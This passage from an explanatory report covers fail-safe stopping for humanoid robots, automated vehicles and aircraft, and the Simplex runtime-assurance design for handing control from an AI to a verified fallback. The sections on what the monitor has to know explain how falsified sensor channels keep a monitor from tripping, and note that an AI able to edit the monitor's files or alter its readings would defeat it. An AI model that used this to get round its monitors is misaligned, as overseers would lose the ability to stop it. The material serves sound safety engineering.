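*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a way to avoid the delay. When the stop command arrives, the system estimates whether the robot can still come to a stable stand. If it can, a stop policy brings it upright. If not, the system switches to a controlled fall, in which the motors damp the joints' movement. The robot responds immediately in both cases, but a controlled fall can still injure someone next to the robot.

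Designers should choose between these responses when they design the robot. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for robots whose authorization to act has been withdrawn. Pressing the button on a humanoid should immediately take control away from the AI running the task. The fallback controller may then need a moment to finish a step or draw back an arm before the robot can stand or kneel safely. Those movements are part of the stop, and the AI that was running the task has no influence over them.

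## Automated vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A stopped car stays upright, and its parking brake can hold it still without a computer. But a stationary car that would be harmless in a car park is a serious danger in the fast lane of a motorway. Engineers therefore plan for a minimal risk condition, which is the stable condition an automated vehicle enters when its trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

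### The definition and its 2021 revision

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The 2021 edition describes the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The 2018 edition, which it directly replaced, had only "a condition".

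Under the older wording, a damaged car driving home at walking pace could arguably have been in a minimal risk condition. The newer wording requires the car to stop before it counts as being in one. Both SAE editions let the vehicle stop in its current lane, leave the active lanes first, or drive back to its depot, depending on the fault and the road.

The level of automation determines who has to get the vehicle there.

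| Level | Who drives | Who must reach the minimal risk condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The automated system, under limited conditions | A person who is ready to take over |
| 4 | The automated system, under limited conditions | The automated system |
| 5 | The automated system, wherever a person could drive | The automated system |

A system's operational design domain is the limited set of conditions it is designed to drive in, such as a mapped part of a city in fair weather. A Level 3 system that reaches the edge of its domain prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because a Level 4 system must manage without a person every time.

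If the person never responds, or a failure completely disables the automated driving system, SAE provides for a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle's other equipment brakes it to a controlled stop along its current path. SAE does not count this as a function of the automated driving system.

### The manoeuvre step by step

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, describes how the automated system should carry out the manoeuvre in a light vehicle:

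1. The system determines that it can no longer drive. A part may have failed, the vehicle may be about to leave its operational design domain, or a Level 3 user may have ignored a request to take over. A temporary stop does not count if the system can still drive.
2. It chooses a type of manoeuvre to suit the traffic and whatever still works on the vehicle.
3. It brakes, and for some types it also steers. Collision avoidance keeps running in parallel.
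4. Once the vehicle has stopped, a standstill function keeps it there.

The simplest minimal risk manoeuvre is the straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without following its lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. A road-shoulder stop takes it out of traffic. This may mean crossing other lanes, so the vehicle must still be able to detect traffic to the side and rear. The manoeuvre is meant to be the safest achievable stop, not the quickest, and the vehicle may break traffic rules to carry it out.

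UN Regulation 157 puts numbers on this for systems that drive a car along a motorway at Level 3. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts the manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless a severe failure forces it to act earlier. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², roughly half of what a car can achieve on a dry road. From a speed *v* of 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a deceleration *a* of 4 m/s² gives

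t = v / a = 36.1 / 4 ≈ 9 s

d = v² / 2a = 36.1² / 8 ≈ 163 m

The car covers another 361 m in the 10 seconds before it brakes, so it travels more than half a kilometre between the request and coming to a stop. At the original limit of 60 km/h, braking took about 4 seconds and covered about 35 m.

Somebody or something has to steer for those 9 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that drove straight for 163 m would end up about 13 m to the side of its lane, more than three lane widths away. The car therefore needs brakes, steering, power and some way of following the road that all keep working after the fault that caused the stop. In this respect the manoeuvre resembles a category 1 stop, in which the motors stay under control until the machine stands still.

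Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems. WP.29, the UN forum responsible for it, scheduled a June 2026 vote on a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

### Reaching a minimal risk set

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of methods for planning around faults and surprises, express the requirement mathematically. Let *x_k* be the vehicle's state at time step *k*. A fail-safe policy is valid if there is some finite step *K* such that

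x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and x_k ∈ X_MRC for all k ≥ K

*X_safe* contains the states that violate no safety constraint, such as avoiding collisions, and *X_MRC* is the subset that counts as a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must reach *X_MRC* in finite time, stay within *X_safe* on the way and be able to remain in *X_MRC*. The safe-stoppable envelope for humanoid robots has the same structure, but it requires only a chosen probability of success.

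Both sets depend on what has gone wrong, which Zheng and colleagues call the mode. A car with working cameras may be able to reach the shoulder, while a car that has lost them may only be able to stop in its lane. In one project they describe, a car that had lost all external positioning made a "blind safe stop" using only its wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors.

A planner can also prepare for the stop before anything fails. In a method that Zheng and colleagues attribute to Pek and Althoff, the car keeps checking that it has a path to a safe state within a limited time. The path is guaranteed to be safe only if other road users behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. Most such methods also assume that the car detects the fault immediately and correctly.

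The formula does not specify what belongs in *X_MRC*. A designer who included every stationary position could prove that a car always reaches the set, even if the car always stopped in the fast lane. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that current designs rarely connect their formal targets to the minimal risk conditions in regulations.

### How much risk is minimal

"Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, explained in a 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach under the circumstances, then every system that stops has reached it. A car that can stop only in its own lane would then qualify as Level 4, and the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 would disappear.

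Smith had earlier proposed a ranking of stopping places, from stopping on the spot or in an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the entrance of a hospital's emergency department. The 2022 article also distinguishes the condition a system *can* attain from the condition people should *expect* of it. The expected condition takes account of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but makes no allowance for weaknesses in the automated driving system itself.

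In one of Smith's examples, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is all that anyone can expect. In another, a collision with a deer destroys the sensors. The car can still move and the shoulder is still there, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. A system that stops in the lane has failed to reach that condition, even though stopping there may be the best it can do.

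SAE has good reasons to be vague. The best available place to stop depends on the road and the fault, and a fixed rule would sometimes send a car across three lanes of traffic it could no longer see. ISO left the decision to start a manoeuvre out of its standard because there are many possible triggers and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Smith's proposal mostly avoids the objection to a fixed rule, since it sets a minimum only where the road and the vehicle allow something better. Its weak point, as Smith admits, is the boundary between the driving system and the vehicle. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

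*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines the risks that remain after a vehicle has stopped. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. The rules do not explain what to do if the cause remains. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in a motorway lane and moving it, even though the fault could make it swerve and the radio link could drop partway. A stopping place can also become more dangerous as the traffic changes.

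One study listed nearly 30 reasons for starting a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. The participants judged that the vehicle could reach a stop safely in most of these cases, but that in some it would keep driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. This is expert judgement, not a measurement of how often vehicles stop safely. It supports the suggestion, which regulators could apply today, that an automated vehicle should not drive on a road where its only possible stop carries an unacceptable risk. That might exclude some tunnels, bridges and motorways without shoulders, even if the vehicle drives well on them.

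### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave these figures when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

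Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to clear the lane when it should have stayed where it was. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

The car was already in a stable, stopped condition before it pulled over. It caused further injury by moving to a place that would normally rank higher. In the terms of Zheng and colleagues, it had identified the wrong mode and so headed for the wrong set. A ranking of stopping places cannot prevent this unless the car first establishes that it can move without hurting anyone. The cautious rule is for the car to stay put after any collision until somebody has checked underneath it, though this means blocking a lane even after minor scrapes.

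### Stops that obstruct other people

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping is often the wrong response. They collected incidents from news reports, a legislative hearing and city filings, and classified each as a failure of perception, planning or control. Their table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. In one, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

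The table shows that such stops happen, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues call it a small but representative sample, but they give no selection rule to show that it is representative. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing of the California State Assembly in April 2024. One entry concerns a food-delivery robot, and others concern cars that drove when they should not have, such as through emergency scenes or away from police. They also attribute the additional harm in the Cruise case to the sudden stop, although the dragging happened when the car moved again.

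Their remedy is to let people direct the vehicle through gestures, speech or remote guidance. They cite a system that understood traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Directing the car could have helped in the Austin shooting if the car was still able to drive, but it would not help a car that had stopped because its cameras had failed. Remote guidance also needs a working connection and a free operator, and a fault that affects many cars at once can remove both.

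### When a whole fleet stops

In 2023, around 10 robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, according to a city filing that Tandon and colleagues cite. Their operator, Cruise, blamed wireless congestion from a music festival.

A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it reported that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that they could go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and cars stood waiting in the road. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

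An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) described these halts as a minimal risk strategy. By ISO's definition, a car that was only waiting for an answer had made a temporary stop, since it could still drive, but it would have held up the drivers behind it just the same.

The largest of these stoppages happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of robotaxis at 100 or more (The Express Tribune, 2026). The doors still opened, but GDN Online reports that some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Police said that nobody was injured and that they suspected a system failure.

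*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot, and that several other vehicles rear-ended them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is not an official finding, and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan for about four months, and ifeng reported in August that it was running again in three districts.

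A stop that is reasonable for one car can be dangerous when a hundred cars make it, partly because each stop is chosen on the assumption that traffic can get around the car. One car on a shoulder leaves the road open, but the shoulder may not have room for the next nine. Kröger and Brettin, who studied only private cars, note that fleets raise this problem of space. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, every car can be inside its own *X_MRC* while the road network is in an unsafe state, with no route left for an ambulance.

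A shared fault can also stop many cars at once. Suppose that a city has 1,000 robotaxis, that each breaks down independently about once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that a crew needs half an hour to clear each one. An average of 0.5 cars would then be blocking a road at any moment, and the chance of 100 breaking down together would be practically zero. But if all the cars rely on the same software, map or cloud service, one fault can stop them all. Power grids face a similar danger when many generators disconnect at once.

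Recovery then takes far longer, because the operator has staff for isolated breakdowns. If *N* cars need help, each takes a time *s*, and *m* people or crews work in parallel, the last car is free after about

T = N s / m

If 10 crews have to deal with 100 cars and each car takes half an hour, they need 5 hours to deal with them all. The same formula applies to remote guidance. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If 700 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 5 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

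One remedy is to equip each car to clear the road without outside help. The ifeng commentary reports that in June 2026 China completed a draft mandatory national standard that requires this. The vehicle must manage with its own systems when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China resumed authorising robotaxis the following month, after a suspension of several months.

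An operator can also withdraw its cars gradually. Gradual withdrawal is a safer way to shut down an AI driver across a fleet than commanding every car to stop where it is, which would repeat what happened in Wuhan. The operator would stop assigning new trips, let the cars finish their current ones if the driving system was still trustworthy enough, and send them to separate parking places in stages. If the system was not trustworthy enough, a fallback controller on each car would have to park it.

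The cars also need enough energy left to move. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in traffic during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 drained their batteries and blocked the road for hours. Waymo had more warning before the floods of 18 November. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to the incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record). Two cars still stalled, one of them in a flooded junction.

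## Handing control from an AI to a simpler controller

After an AI loses control authority, a second controller has to finish a humanoid's step or park a robotaxi. The best-known design for this handover is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers call Simplex and its later variants runtime assurance.

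### The parts of a Simplex system

In normal operation, a capable but unverified main controller runs the machine. It may be a neural network, a complicated flight program or a person. The machine also has a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor keeps checking whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from its present state. Before the fallback loses that ability, a switch disconnects the main controller from the actuators and connects the fallback.

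Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain why the fallback can be much less capable than the main controller. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a faster program that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and a simple checker then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, and the fast program can only affect how long it takes. Similarly, a vehicle's fallback controller has to bring it to safety, but doesn't have to complete the trip or save fuel.

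A machine's controller is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks the state that the command would lead to. It allows even a poor command if the fallback could still stabilise the machine from that state. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is far more complex than its secondary one. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

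The argument depends on three conditions: faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the switching software, the fallback must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. An AI agent that could edit files on the computer running the monitor would violate the first condition. Sha's group planned to put the fallback in a dedicated chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

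Engineers don't have to verify the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that they also don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which is a great advantage when developers keep retraining an AI model. But the paper warns that the method should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

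### The safe, recoverable and trigger sets

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives exact definitions for the states in which each controller should be in charge. The paper is about learned controllers that balance traffic between the cells of a mobile phone network, but the definitions apply to other systems too. If *x* measures how far the system is from its target, there are three sets:

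- The safe set contains the states with |x| ≤ x_max, where the system is within its safety limit.
- The recoverable set contains the states with |x| ≤ r, from which the fallback can return the system to its target without leaving the safe set.
- The trigger set contains the states with |x| ≤ τ, where the monitor leaves the main controller in charge. The switch operates when the system leaves this set.

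The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, and the recoverable set inside the safe set, so τ ≤ r ≤ x_max.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between safe and recoverable states with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car is in a safe state because it has not hit anything, but even with hard braking of 8 m/s², it would need about 125 m to stop. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat every safe state as recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues call the recoverable set the "safe set", which can confuse readers who compare the two papers. For walking robots, the safe-stoppable envelope corresponds to the recoverable set.

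### A worked example

Take a system whose deviation grows by a fifth at every step unless something pushes back:

x(next) = 1.2x + u

Here *u* is the push from whichever controller is in charge. The safe limit is 8, and the fallback can push by at most 1 in either direction. Negative deviations behave the same way in reverse, so it is enough to consider positive ones.

With the fallback pushing back as hard as it can, the deviation shrinks only if

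1.2x − 1 < x, which means x < 5

The fallback can therefore recover only states below 5. If it starts from x₀ and keeps up its full push, the state after *k* steps is

x_k = 5 + 1.2^k (x₀ − 5)

From 4, the deviation falls to 3.8 and then 3.56, and the fallback can bring it to zero on the ninth step. From 6, it rises to 6.2 and then 6.44, and it passes 8 on the seventh step. At exactly 5, the fallback can hold the deviation steady but cannot reduce it. The fallback also cannot recover the system from deviations between 5 and 8, although these states look safe.

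The trigger has to be lower still, because switching takes time. Suppose that the untrusted controller can push by 0.5 in the wrong direction and that the switch takes one step. The state must still be below 5 after that step:

1.2τ + 0.5 < 5, so τ < 3.75

If the switch takes two steps, the untrusted controller gets two pushes:

1.2(1.2τ + 0.5) + 0.5 < 5, so τ < 2.71

For a delay of *d* steps, the limit is 7.5/1.2^d − 2.5. It falls to about 0.01 at six steps and is negative at seven. With a seven-step delay, the untrusted controller could push the system from zero to beyond recovery before the fallback acted, so no trigger would work.

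Even an accurate monitor is therefore useless if it trips too late. One that trips at 6 warns several steps before any harm occurs, but the fallback can no longer prevent that harm.

The fallback also needs enough actuator power. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger fallback.

| Largest fallback push | Recoverable below | Trigger below, one-step switch | Trigger below, two-step switch |
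|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.71 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 6.25 | 4.79 |

Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more power than the controller it replaces. In this example, equal power would still work, but the AI could operate in very few states. With a push of 1.6, the recoverable set covers the whole safe set. Al-Eryani also simulated a fallback that was too weak, in which attackers overloaded a phone cell with genuine traffic. The fallback handled 2 extra sessions per period but not 5, even though the monitor had accurate load data and switched correctly.

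Most importantly, the monitor must keep the system within the trigger set from the moment the AI starts work. A person who decides to withdraw the AI's control authority can't wait for the system to become recoverable. If the AI routinely runs the system at 6, the stop will fail whenever somebody orders it. Under this restriction, the AI can never use the states between 3.75 and 8, even if it would handle them well.

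### Finding the boundary on a real machine

Few real machines have a recoverable set that an engineer can find by solving one inequality. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. Engineers can compute a set in advance, but for complex machines the calculation may be impractical or give a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback as the machine runs. From the current state, it predicts what the fallback would do over the next few seconds and checks that the machine would stay safe and reach a state where it could remain, such as a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. The simulation can take account of changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

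The designer must also choose when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the machine is back inside the boundary, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a release condition is met. If people have stopped trusting the AI, that condition should include a person's approval. Some newer designs alter the main controller's commands just enough to keep the machine safe, instead of switching controllers. These designs suit occasional errors better than a loss of trust, because the AI keeps most of the control.

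### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent working aircraft from flying into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

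Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The fallback performs only this maneuver. It cannot navigate, land or fight, but it only has to get the aircraft away from the ground.

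Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, but the unconscious student could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate the aircraft had been falling, a few more seconds of delay would probably have been fatal. Lockheed Martin adds that the student came round during the recovery and pulled up harder.

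Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably as of a different date. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from such crashes. Measuring its success in service would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

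Other countries are still adopting the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up its version, and the software was still in testing in October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon get it too.

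Auto GCAS is designed to wait until the last moment. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, says the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would interfere with their work. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, an option that a system for containing an AI could not give its main controller.

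The F-16's record is good evidence that a very limited fallback can save a machine when the switch is fast enough, but it is weaker evidence about AI controllers. Pilots rarely need rescuing, whereas an AI trained to maximise performance might operate close to the point that triggers the switch most of the time, and so depend on the monitor far more often.

### Learned controllers and ranked fallbacks

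Robots controlled by learned models may need more than one fallback, because stopping is only the beginning of getting a robot out of trouble. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, rank four of them. Their robot considers up to 16 short sequences of movements, and a fixed set of eight checks removes any that would break a safety rule. The checks cover collisions, joint limits, balance and whether the robot could still brake in time afterwards. A learned model ranks the remaining sequences by expected risk and progress, but it cannot bring back one that the checks have removed. If none remain, the robot goes through its fallbacks in order:

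1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It backs up to the last position where it had a permitted movement.
3. It generates a larger set of candidates over a shorter period and checks those.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with 600 attempts at household-style manipulation tasks for each version.

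| Version | Collisions | Tasks completed | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 18% | 54% | 12% | 0% |
| With a one-step collision check | 11% | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| With all eight checks | 4% | 55% | 17% | 11% |
| With all eight checks and learned ranking | 3% | 62% | 9% | 8% |

The one-step check tests whether the next movement is safe, while the full set also tests whether the robot could still stop after it. The drop in collisions from 11% to 4% is consistent with the distinction between safe and recoverable states, although the other added checks probably contributed. The full set alone also left the robot stuck more often, but the learned ranking more than offset this by selecting better movements from those permitted.

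The complete system used one of its four fallbacks in 8% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should report how often each fallback is used, since a robot that keeps stopping is safe but useless, but they give only this combined figure. A person had to intervene in 12% of attempts with the complete system and 21% with the learned policy alone. Their ranking starts with a stop that is always available, so a machine without a safe stopped state, such as an aircraft in flight, would need a different first step.

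### What the monitor has to know

Every movement in Zhong and colleagues' complete system had passed all eight checks, yet 3% of attempts still ended in a collision. The checks cover only the hazards in their model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues say the checks can miss a transparent obstacle, an unexpected load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps in after the check. Auto GCAS has similar limits. AFRL says it relies on GPS and a terrain database, and avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system.

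A fault can also change the machine so that the fallback can no longer recover from states that used to be recoverable. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this by adding a monitor that measures how far the machine's behaviour departs from its model. Control switches to the fallback if the machine nears the boundary of its recoverable states or if the model no longer fits.

Sensor errors shrink the range of states in which the AI can operate. In the worked example with a one-step switch, suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.5. To catch every true state above 3.75, the monitor must trip at a reading of 3.25. It may then interrupt the AI when the true state is only just above 2.75, well within the recoverable set. Each false alarm reduces availability, because the fallback does less useful work than the AI.

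Deliberately falsified readings are harder to handle than missing ones. Al-Eryani considers an attacker who can falsify *q* of the monitor's measurement channels and also influence the AI's commands. To keep the system safe without interrupting the AI needlessly, the monitor must be able to work out the system's state after losing any 2*q* channels. The number is 2*q* rather than *q* because the attacker can make the *q* falsified channels agree with a false state that looks harmless. If only *q* other channels contradict them, the monitor can't determine which group is correct.

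In a simulated network of six cells, an attacker who controlled two channels drove the true state to 53 times the safe limit. The monitor's estimate fell to under a tenth of the limit, so the monitor never switched to the fallback controller. Another monitor, which assumed the worst state consistent with the readings, switched in time. But an attacker can exploit that caution to trigger the fallback at will. A better remedy is to give the monitor sensors that nobody else can influence. In this network, three trusted counters made the monitor reliable even if all six phone-report channels were false.

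The same reasoning applies if the AI can alter the readings itself, so the monitor should not depend on what the AI reports. Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that judged five software agents by whether their messages agreed. Every agent accurately reported what it inferred from falsified data, so their messages matched and the monitor detected no problem while the network left its safe set.

### When there is no verified fallback

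A Simplex system needs a measurable state, a boundary around the safe states and a fallback that works everywhere inside the recoverable set. Engineers can supply all three for an F-16 near the ground because the danger is specific and one manoeuvre deals with it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, the large models behind today's general-purpose AI. It proposes using these models to translate what the sensors detect into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which ordinary software can then check. But it acknowledges that the description is often incomplete in open-ended surroundings, and that better perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty.

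*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adapts the approach to models that make small talk, support autism therapy at home and help calm pupils at school. An observer model checks each proposed response and can block it, redirect the conversation or have the main model try again. The researchers don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into rules. Their system also has no verified controller to take over, so a rejected response may be replaced by another from the same unverified model.

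A household robot that takes any instruction has the same problem in physical form. If it loses its AI, the fallback has to turn off the hob if the robot was frying food, or keep holding the person if it was helping someone out of a bath. Engineers could verify a fallback for each of these tasks, but only if they knew about the task beforehand.

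## Aircraft that must keep flying through a failure

An airliner's fallback has a narrower job than a household robot's, but it cannot begin by stopping the aircraft, which may be over an ocean and hours from landing. Flight control therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. Designers achieve this mainly through redundancy, installing more computers, sensors and actuators than the aircraft needs at any one time.

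### Detecting a fault and outvoting it

When two computers calculate the same command and their outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Suppose the command is for the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, and the outputs are 2 degrees and 9 degrees. The system can disconnect both computers if the aircraft can do without the function they control. An essential function can continue if there is a third computer. If its output is also 2 degrees, the system uses the middle of the three values, 2, and the faulty computer has no effect. Once the system has disconnected that computer, only two remain, and if they disagree there is again no majority.

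The Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three separate systems, each with its own probe facing the oncoming air, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The main flight control computers vote on the readings by taking the middle value. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both. With readings of 275, 272 and 60 knots, they would discard the 60. But if two probes failed together and gave 60 and 62, the middle value would be 62, and the two wrong readings would outvote the correct one. A separate check catches some of these cases by detecting a fall of more than 30 knots in one second.

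The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. Identical computers can share a design error, so Airbus gave the secondary ones different hardware and software. Each flight control computer on the Boeing 777 runs its calculations on three different makes of processor. Such differences reduce shared errors but do not eliminate them. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain.

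### The one-in-a-billion target

European and US rules for large aircraft allow no single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people aboard. Official guidance also limits the average probability of each such failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Assuming that an aircraft has around 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each one may have a probability of

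10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

No single computer is that reliable. Suppose that a computer gives a wrong output once in 100,000 hours, so its hourly failure probability *p* is 10⁻⁵. If three such computers fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong in the same hour is about 3*p*², or 0.3 in a billion. But if a share *β* of each computer's failures affects all three at once, the chance becomes roughly

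βp + 3p²

| Share of failures that affect all three | Chance of a wrong majority per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 in a billion | Meets it |
| 0.01% | 1.3 in a billion | Just misses it |
| 1% | 100 in a billion | 100 times too high |
| All | 10,000 in a billion | 10,000 times too high |

Three copies of one learned model belong in the last row when the fault is a mistake in what the model learned. The copies contain the same numbers, so they produce the same output from the same camera image, and the vote is unanimous even when that output is wrong. Running them on separate computers protects only against faults such as a broken chip. Training three models separately helps, but if they learn from the same data, they tend to do badly in the same rare situations. Researchers reported in 2013 that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools another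 trained on different examples. A learned model is better paired with a conventional fallback controller, which is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

A manufacturer also cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 10 hours a day would take more than 800 years to fly that long. Certification of conventional flight software relies instead on a disciplined development process, in which engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns that this method may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

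### From normal to direct law

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the rule that converts the stick signals into surface movements. When the A330 loses computers or sensor data, it switches to a law that relies less on what has failed. BEA describes the main laws as follows.

| Law | Moving the stick forward or back commands | Moving the stick sideways commands | Protections |
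|---|---|---|---|
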